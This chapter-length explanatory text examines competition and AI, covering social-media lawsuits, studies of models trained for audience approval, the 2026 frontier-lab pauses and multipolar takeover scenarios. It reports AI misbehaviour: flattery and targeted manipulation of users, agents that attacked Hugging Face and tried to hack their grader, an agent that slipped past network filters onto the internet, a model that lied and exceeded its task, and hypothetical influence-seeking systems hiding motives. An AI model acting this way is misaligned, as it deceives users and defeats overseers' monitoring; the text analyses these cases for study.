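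In August, Meta settled with 47 states a week into a trial in Oakland, California. The company agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026), or about one month of its 2025 revenue. The changes to its products may matter more than the payment. Meta agreed to cap the time children can spend on Facebook and Instagram each day, stop sending them notifications during school hours and limit the display of "like" counts (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

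Another Los Angeles trial began in October, against Meta and Snap, the maker of Snapchat. Two plaintiffs complained of features such as endless scrolling and Snapstreaks (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*, 2026). Meta settled with one of them during jury selection, and both continued their cases against Snap (*Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026).

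Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) accuses Meta of putting growth metrics ahead of safety, but warns people who welcomed the verdicts to think about what they are cheering for. One difficulty is holding a company responsible for a design without also judging the content, since endless scrolling is harmless if there is nothing worth reading.

The trials are weak evidence about how often social media harms children. A jury decides whether a company harmed a particular person, and the states settled their case before the jury reached a verdict. The cases do change incentives, much as a fine did for the two fish farms. But the August settlement binds only Meta, and a teenager who reaches the daily limit on Instagram can open a rival app. Lawsuits will change the whole market only if the other companies expect to lose too.

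### Language models trained to sell, campaign and post

Unlike a feed, which chooses among posts that people have written, a language model can write whatever the audience rewards. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win over an audience. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay on multipolar traps.

They used two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 8 billion parameters each, and gave them three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. The training worked as follows:

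1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or article, and reasons in writing before each one.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, plays 20 people with different personalities. Each gives its thoughts on the two messages and picks one.
3. In the first training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it.
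4. In the second method, *text feedback*, the model also learns to predict what each member of the audience thought.

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on 1,024 new items per task. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for deception and other harmful content. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. With text feedback, the results were:

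| Task | Model | Wins against original version | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

"Deceptive" here means misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts increased too, but stayed below 2%.

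The paper's summary makes these effects sound much larger by reporting that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% is a difference in percentage points, because Qwen won 57.5% of comparisons instead of 50%. The 188.6% is a relative increase. Disinformation rose by 3.1 percentage points, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024.

Llama's disinformation rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou report an average increase of 71% across both models and both training methods, but this average depends heavily on Qwen's low starting point. When both models' posts are pooled, text feedback raised the share containing disinformation only from about 4.7% to 5.2%.

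Two other pairs of figures in the summary mix results from different experiments. The first pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning, which raised deception by only 5.7%, and the 14.0% rise comes from text feedback. The second pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. The training method that produced Qwen's rise increased its votes by only 2.4 points.

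El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, showing them pairs with one pitch from before training with text feedback and one from after. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. Training had raised misrepresentation in Llama's pitches by only 0.3 percentage points, so deception is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. They did not run the same test for campaign statements or social media posts.

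It is also unclear whether the deceptive messages won because they were deceptive. One sales pitch said a watch case was silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and that claim might well attract a buyer. But one of the paper's examples of disinformation gives the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78, which seems more like carelessness than persuasion. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly any more successful. Perhaps this kind of training makes a small model less accurate whatever the audience prefers. Training another copy of the model on randomly chosen messages would help test this.

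El and Zou describe their results as a race to the bottom, but the training compares two messages from the same model, and a monopolist could train its sales model the same way. The experiment is therefore better evidence about optimising for approval than about competition. Competition would matter if it led companies to adopt such training, or to keep using it after they noticed the deception.

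### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it, a kind of flattery researchers call *sycophancy*. It called bad business ideas brilliant and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

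OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several rewards at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly. The new reward, along with other changes, weakened the one that had kept flattery in check.

The warning signs were easy to overlook because the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process and released it anyway. OpenAI has since said that such problems can block a release.

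OpenAI could correct the mistake quickly because the flattery was obvious and the previous version still existed. Milder flattery is harder to notice, especially if only some users receive it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else well. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

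*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 leading language models with people who answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

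OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its next major model, GPT-5, gave flattering answers to less than 6% of questions designed to provoke flattery, down from 14.5%. Companies have since replaced the models in all of these studies, so the figures are a poor guide to how much the models of late 2026 flatter people.

The incentive to flatter will probably outlast any one model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI brought the old one back for paying customers within days. Some of those users probably missed a familiar style more than the praise. But a company can't easily tell from its sales figures which of the two its customers want, and it may lose them if a rival's model is more flattering.

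## The race between AI companies

An AI company can lose customers to a rival whose model is more flattering, and it can also fall behind technically. The fear of falling behind affects how long a company tests a new model and how carefully it trains the next one. Since 2025, developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have loosened some precautions because of their rivals, but they have also stopped or delayed work for safety reasons while rivals carried on.

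### Less testing and looser promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said that they found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed the shorter testing time on pressure to release models before competitors. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is probably true of routine checks, but automated tests are less likely to find dangers that nobody thought to look for.

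Companies also rewrote their safety policies with rivals in mind. In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. The new version allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind had already written in its policy that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

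In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

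Kaplan's explanation is unusually direct evidence that competition changed a safety policy. The OpenAI and Google clauses are weaker evidence, because a company that reserves the right to lower a standard may never do so.

### What employees and experts think

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement. It says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that competition gives every company and every country a strong reason not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one.

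The signatories included Kaplan and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. These people help set the pace of the race, yet they asked for outside help to slow it. Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the early experiment on overoptimised reward models, said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

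The statement is good evidence that many insiders feel competitive pressure, but weaker evidence of how strong that pressure is. This is because the signatories chose to sign, and because blaming competition is convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI anyway.

In a larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from inside and outside the companies to rate 24 risks from AI over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their minds. The survey had three rounds, all in late 2025.

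One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to deploy AI and become more likely to release unsafe systems. If organisations added no further safeguards against AI risks, the experts expected competitive dynamics to do harm with an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, which tied with AI systems that have dangerous capabilities for the highest score. They also gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophe (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). With practical safeguards, they put that chance at 10% or less, while five of the 24 risks remained above 10%.

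The percentages need careful reading. "Catastrophe" included financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as a million deaths, and experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. The risks also overlap, since a race could be the reason that somebody builds a dangerous system. Even with safeguards, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be more than

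1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

Probably few of the experts believe that. The ranking is therefore more informative than the percentages, though it is based on experts' expectations rather than on observed effects of competition. The study's many co-authors include The Anh Han, who has built several race models, so the panel's views are not wholly independent of those models.

### Pauses, a cancelled model and a delay

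Within weeks of the employees' statement, companies began to slow some of their work. These are the main cases from 2026:

| Announced | Company | What it did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | A cyberattack by its own agents, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking |
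| September | OpenAI | Paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got onto the live internet |
| September | OpenAI | Cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

The cyberattack behind the first pause hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was reward hacking on a much larger scale than a boat going in circles. A group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored their work.

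OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It isolated the computers that run code written by models and extended its automatic monitoring. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

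It also quantified one of these costs. Monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, so a company that monitored half of its models' work would spend about 10% more to run them. Models of AI races usually use an assumed value for this kind of cost.

Anthropic did not follow at first. In August it said that it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Less than a month later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry had to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and that a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He thought that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much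 about dangerous behaviour from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that others could check whether the companies kept their promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate worldwide, including with China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but no company can take the second alone. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law, which is meant to protect customers from cartels, restricts what rivals may agree on. The law could therefore keep companies in a multipolar trap.

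OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent was supposed to practise searching a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) that OpenAI had assumed the model could not get online and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the pause to its other most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

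OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The company had been expected to sell the model as a major improvement, so cancelling it was a sacrifice. But OpenAI had already released three other models that month (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so the decision probably cost it only weeks of sales.

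### How much time does a six-week delay buy?

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run from November to January. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

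Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a much smaller figure. A model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works, predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

The two views are compatible because they concern different things. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Rivals also keep working. If a company is one month ahead of its nearest rival and delays for six weeks, the first dangerous model arrives at most a month later, because the rival builds it instead. A delay can therefore set one company back considerably while giving the world very little extra time.

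The delay also has benefits besides time. Anthropic said that it wanted to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Better security could prevent a theft even if the delay adds only a few days. Nobody outside the company can yet judge how much safer the six weeks have made the model.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. This could matter more than the pretraining delay, because it slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland estimates that if the wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The legal minimum of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three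 and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed to make the risks very small. Amodei thinks the right choices can achieve this without a pause. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

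### Four explanations of the slowdown

Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, present the slowdown as real caution. Altman said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). The companies did make sacrifices, and OpenAI's came after failures it had disclosed itself. Amodei says Anthropic's delay did not follow any incident.

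Amodei also thinks competition can raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, because a few researchers are very valuable to all these companies, but the evidence is his own account. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, which is not worth it if the improved safety is still inadequate.

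The Chinese state press sees a commercial advantage for American AI companies in their executives' calls for a slowdown. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the Global Times quoted analysts who said that the leading American companies wanted to use their temporary lead to set lasting rules. Large companies can afford audits and tests that would burden small ones. The newspaper noted that Amodei's first essay appeared the day after reports of Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. David Sacks, a former White House official, also accused the companies of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to protect itself.

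The newspaper has its own interest here, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, but the point about audits is sound regardless of motive. The point about timing is weaker. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the announcement could not have helped to sell them. Amodei also opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with new safety laws, which would be odd if he only wanted protection. The point about spending is harder to dismiss, because a company that has to pay for a decade of computing power has not planned for a long pause.

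An AI company that is short of computing power could also lose less by pausing its training than it seems, if it can use some of the same machines to serve paying customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

President Trump treats slowing down as a handicap. In September he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but then said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as putting the lead at 6 to 12 months at most. If each week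 of delay shortened that lead by a week, a six-week pause would use up between 12% and 23% of it. If the pause shortened the lead by only two or three days, it would use up about 1%. The handicap is small so far, but the pause of several years that some critics want could use up the whole lead unless China paused too.

The fourth explanation is that the incentives are too strong for voluntary restraint to last. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) expresses concern that the two leading companies have to keep up with the market and justify their valuations. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and in late November it proposed limits that every developer would have to meet, according to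 *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

This last explanation seems the most useful because it does not depend on anyone's private motives. Both sincere and cynical executives would find a two-week pause much easier than a two-year one. The explanation also fits the companies' requests for rules that bind their rivals, although a company seeking regulatory capture would make the same request.

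### Electricity for the race

The race also affects people who neither build AI nor use it. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the AI part of the increase would be around

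0.75 × (1,000 − 485) ≈ 390 terawatt-hours

This is more than the United Kingdom uses in a year.

Companies bear most of the cost of their electricity use because they pay for the power. The externalities are the pollution from power stations and any rise in other customers' bills when a region has to expand its grid. Their size depends on where companies build and how they generate the power. In the Delphi study, experts gave each of five risks, including environmental harm, more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

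Competition explains only part of the demand, since a monopolist with a billion users would also need enormous data centres. But rival companies each train their own models, often with similar abilities, and each has reason to reserve power before the others do. The agency expects grid connection delays and equipment shortages to limit growth, and these limits may slow the race more than any company's promise has. Not all planned data centres will be built.

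### How well do race models fit?

The models fit the looser promises well. OpenAI's clause about rivals rests on nearly the same reasoning as Polborn's model, in which a developer makes nobody safer by being stricter than a reckless rival. The leading American companies are also close in capability, and public tests give each a fair idea of what the others can do. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this combination is dangerous.

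The pauses fit both models less well, because each developer in them chooses its level of safety only once. Real companies can change their minds after an accident, as OpenAI did twice. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of early warning that most race models leave out. OpenAI also paused before Anthropic was willing to, whereas Polborn's model predicts that all developers will be equally reckless.

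Models in which rivals can watch and respond to each other do better, and in these models hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder. This helps explain why Amodei wants evaluators inside each company and why the employees asked for tools before asking for a slowdown. The companies show some sign of responding to each other, since Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps soon after Amodei's first essay appeared. But each company gave its own reasons for its pauses, so they may have been reacting to the same danger rather than to each other.

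The length of the pauses also suggests a more modest version of the theory, in which a company can pause, but only for as long as its lead allows. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can use its lead to work on safety and still win. The three pauses of known length lasted two weeks, eleven days and at least six weeks, while the gaps between companies are usually a few months at most. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 similarly ties a delay to being in the lead. A company that paused for longer than its lead while its rivals carried on would be much stronger evidence against the models.

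This evidence does not separate the effects of competition from other causes, because every company it covers has rivals. OpenAI might have shortened its tests to please investors even without competitors. Researchers could compare New York garages because they had different numbers of competitors nearby. Frontier AI companies all compete in much the same race, so the best available substitute for such a comparison is to see whether a company's precautions change as its lead grows or shrinks.

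## Scenarios in which competing AI systems displace human interests

When AI companies paused work in 2026, they mainly feared what one of their own models might do. This fits an older picture of AI catastrophe, in which a single powerful system with a mistaken goal takes over, like the hypothetical machine that makes paperclips. Some researchers worry instead that many AI systems, each useful to whoever runs it, could together push human interests aside. There are four versions of this idea, each relying on a different mechanism. All concern the future, so the evidence is indirect, but each implies something that people could observe before the worst happened.

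### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, begins with two kinds of goal. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because nobody can quickly check whether the help was any good. The argument then has four steps:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure soon after acting, and badly for other goals.
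2. AI makes trial and error much more powerful, because it can search a huge number of strategies.
3. Organisations with measurable goals therefore do better and come to control more resources.
4. People correct measures that go wrong, but this eventually becomes too complicated for them. They hand the job to AI systems, which also pursue measurable goals.

People would gradually lose the ability to steer society. A police force might reduce reported crime by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors might own ever more valuable shares but depend on advisers who only convince them that their money is having an effect. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they would get richer for a while. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described the most likely danger as a world in which very few people understand the most important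 fields.

The post also describes a more sudden ending. Developers keep the systems that score well in training, and a system that sought influence would score well because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. Tests might therefore not distinguish it from a helpful system. If influence-seeking systems ran much of the economy, a war or cyberattack could set off a chain of failures, after which they would have little reason to keep cooperating. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. Carl Shulman commented that the post's wording hides how much force this ending involves, since by then any effective army would consist of machines.

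Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, disputed the third step in an online exchange with Christiano. Ngo argued that measurable goals win only where success depends on people who look at the measurements. A company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that seeks sustainable growth. Politicians ignore most of what economists tell them about raising GDP, so they do not seem to be under much pressure to improve even that measure. Christiano replied that long-term profit and survival are easy to measure too, and that companies benefit from the close match between these goals and their short-term targets.

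Ngo also doubted that capable AI would be limited to measurable goals. Developers might teach it to reason well on short tasks, and it might then apply that reasoning to long ones, much as people can grasp an unfamiliar goal from a verbal explanation. Christiano agreed that this could work. But a system that has learned to raise a number over 100 days might go on raising it over 10,000 days, because learning to plan further ahead does not teach it to value things that nobody measured.

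Ngo's objection is stronger for products that fail visibly, such as bridges, than for services that buyers cannot easily judge, such as advice. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which led the model to flatter users, gives each side some support. Users' ratings were easy to collect and misleading, but the company noticed the problem within days.

If Christiano is right, the results that organisations report should improve faster than independent measures of the same outcomes. For example, AI tutors might raise exam marks without improving what pupils can do a year later, which would support his argument. The argument would be weaker if AI became as good at helping people with questions whose answers take years to check as it is with questions that can be checked quickly.

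### Companies that need only each other

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells the story of a "production web":

1. Software that can do managers' jobs spreads through nearly every industry, because companies that keep human managers fall behind.
2. The most automated companies find it quickest to deal with each other. Together they cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, so they no longer need other suppliers.
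3. People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies do any harm. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones.
4. By the time people are sure that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen slowly run out.

Critch retells the story with different details. Engineers may lose their jobs before managers do, and banks may automate themselves instead of being left behind. The ending stays the same because competition rewards faster production, whoever supplies it. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. Similarly, repairing or shutting down one company would change little.

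Christiano asked why an automated chief executive loyal to its board would not discuss the problem with the board. Critch answered that the board would already have told the executive to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down. Each board would wish the others had kept their meetings, so the boards would be in a multipolar trap.

Critch also warned that small errors add up. If each decision independently had a 99.99% chance of being what the board wanted, the chance that 10,000 decisions in a row all were would be

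0.9999^10,000 ≈ 37%

Most of the mistakes would probably be harmless or easy to reverse. Their number would matter more if they all tended in the same direction, as they might if speed always took priority.

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much companies would gain by ignoring human values. Christiano thinks that preserving those values would put companies at very little disadvantage, even in the very long run. Critch accepts this for the long run but expects ruthless companies to pull ahead early on. Human supervision could hold a company back much more than sharing its profits would. Suppose two equally large groups of companies reinvest their profits and grow by 20% a year. If one group starts giving 5% of its profits to the public, it will grow by 19% a year and still own 48% of the total after ten years and 30% after a century. If it instead waits for human approval, and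 this halves its growth from 20% to 10%, it will own 30% after ten years and about 1% after fifty.

Critch's story would become more plausible if boards stopped requiring their own approval for major decisions because their rivals had, and said they did so reluctantly. It would become less plausible if companies that kept people in charge of those decisions did as well as the rest.

### Selection among AI systems

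Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection: AI systems differ from each other, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. In nature, selection often favours animals that harm others, such as lions that kill cubs fathered by their rivals. Hendrycks expects competition to similarly favour "selfish" AI systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread, often at people's expense, whether or not they intend it.

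One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second system has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy it. New generations of AI could eventually appear within minutes of each other, leaving people little time to react.

The definition of selfishness is very broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats the argument in shorter form, counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people jobless, even if it has no idea what a human is. Mechanical looms had much the same effect, so to show that selfish AI would be a catastrophe, Hendrycks also has to show that it would escape human control.

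The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs meet the same three conditions. Breeders wanted many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, so they did not let aggressive ones breed. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, they can select for obedience too. OpenAI did something like this when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over poor results in alignment tests.

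Breeding does not guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs. Customers may also prefer traits that are bad for them. For example, user complaints helped bring back GPT-4o, which tended to flatter people. More worryingly, a selfish system could hide its motives from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich point out that this scenario assumes the system is already selfish, when Hendrycks needs to explain how selection made it selfish. But they agree that AI systems would be very dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money.

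One test is to compare successive generations of commercial AI systems. If they became better at evading limits even though developers tried to remove that trait, this would support Hendrycks's argument. If they kept getting better at respecting limits while competition stayed fierce, breeding would be a better analogy than natural selection.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they cannot work without them. The argument has five main steps:

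1. People influence institutions on purpose, for example by voting or going on strike. They also influence them simply by being needed as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. AI could replace people in most of these roles.
3. Institutions would then have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to make them.
4. Losses in one area would cause losses in others. A company that no longer needs workers, for instance, could spend some of its profits on lobbying against rules that protect them.
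5. Eventually people might have no real influence, and perhaps not even enough to live on.

In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI took over most of the work, people would also lose most of the income they spend.

Governments could tax AI companies and distribute the money to citizens. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this would move the problem rather than solve it, because citizens would depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on them. People might stay rich but lose their say over how society develops. In a worse scenario, AI companies would outbid them for land and energy.

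Competition between countries has often helped ordinary people, because governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. If machines did the work and the fighting, the same competition could favour governments that spent less on their citizens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists new competitive pressures, alongside misaligned AI, among the challenges people should prepare for.

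States that live on oil money give some idea of what might happen, because they need little tax from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they depend less on the public. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich democracies also pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while most other adults still have jobs.

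A country where AI companies had replaced workers as the main source of tax revenue would be a good test of the argument. The argument would gain support if the government paid less attention to voters than before, but lose much of its force if policy still followed what voters wanted.

### What changes without a single culprit

| Scenario | Who is at fault | How fast | Is aligning each system enough? |
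|---|---|---|---|
| One powerful system | Mainly its developer | Possibly very fast | Yes, if nobody builds a misaligned one |
| Measurable goals | Everyone who relies on the measures | Slow, perhaps with a sudden end | Largely, if the systems also pursue what nobody can measure |
| Production web | Many companies, none of them decisive | Slow or fast | No |
| Selection | Those who copy the most successful systems | Faster as AI builds more AI | Only if nearly every developer does it |
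| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that follow their incentives | Slow | No |

A board that stops supervising its AI because its rivals have done so knows what it is giving up, so it is still to blame even when many other companies are too.

The speeds in these scenarios are guesses. In the fastest version of Critch's story, automated bargaining programs have made deals with almost every major company within 150 days. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate in which Critch gave a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. That estimate is a personal judgement, not the output of a model.

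A developer can test a system for a mistaken goal before releasing it, but no such test would show how thousands of companies will use it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the safety work would have to come after release, in managing how AI enters society and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

### Could people still step in?

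Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including those of Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, for leaving out people's reactions. Owners can dismiss managers, voters can replace governments and regulators can close companies, yet in these scenarios each change makes the next one worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects conflict instead, and thinks it may begin before the most capable AI arrives, because people act on what they expect to happen.

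Christiano and Kulveit mention resistance but expect it to fail because, for example, a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Governments can sometimes solve this problem with a treaty, as they did with CFCs. But they had a visible hole in the ozone layer to persuade them, whereas the production web gives people cheap goods until very late. Jedlička's historical analogies make resistance seem likely but do not show that it would succeed.

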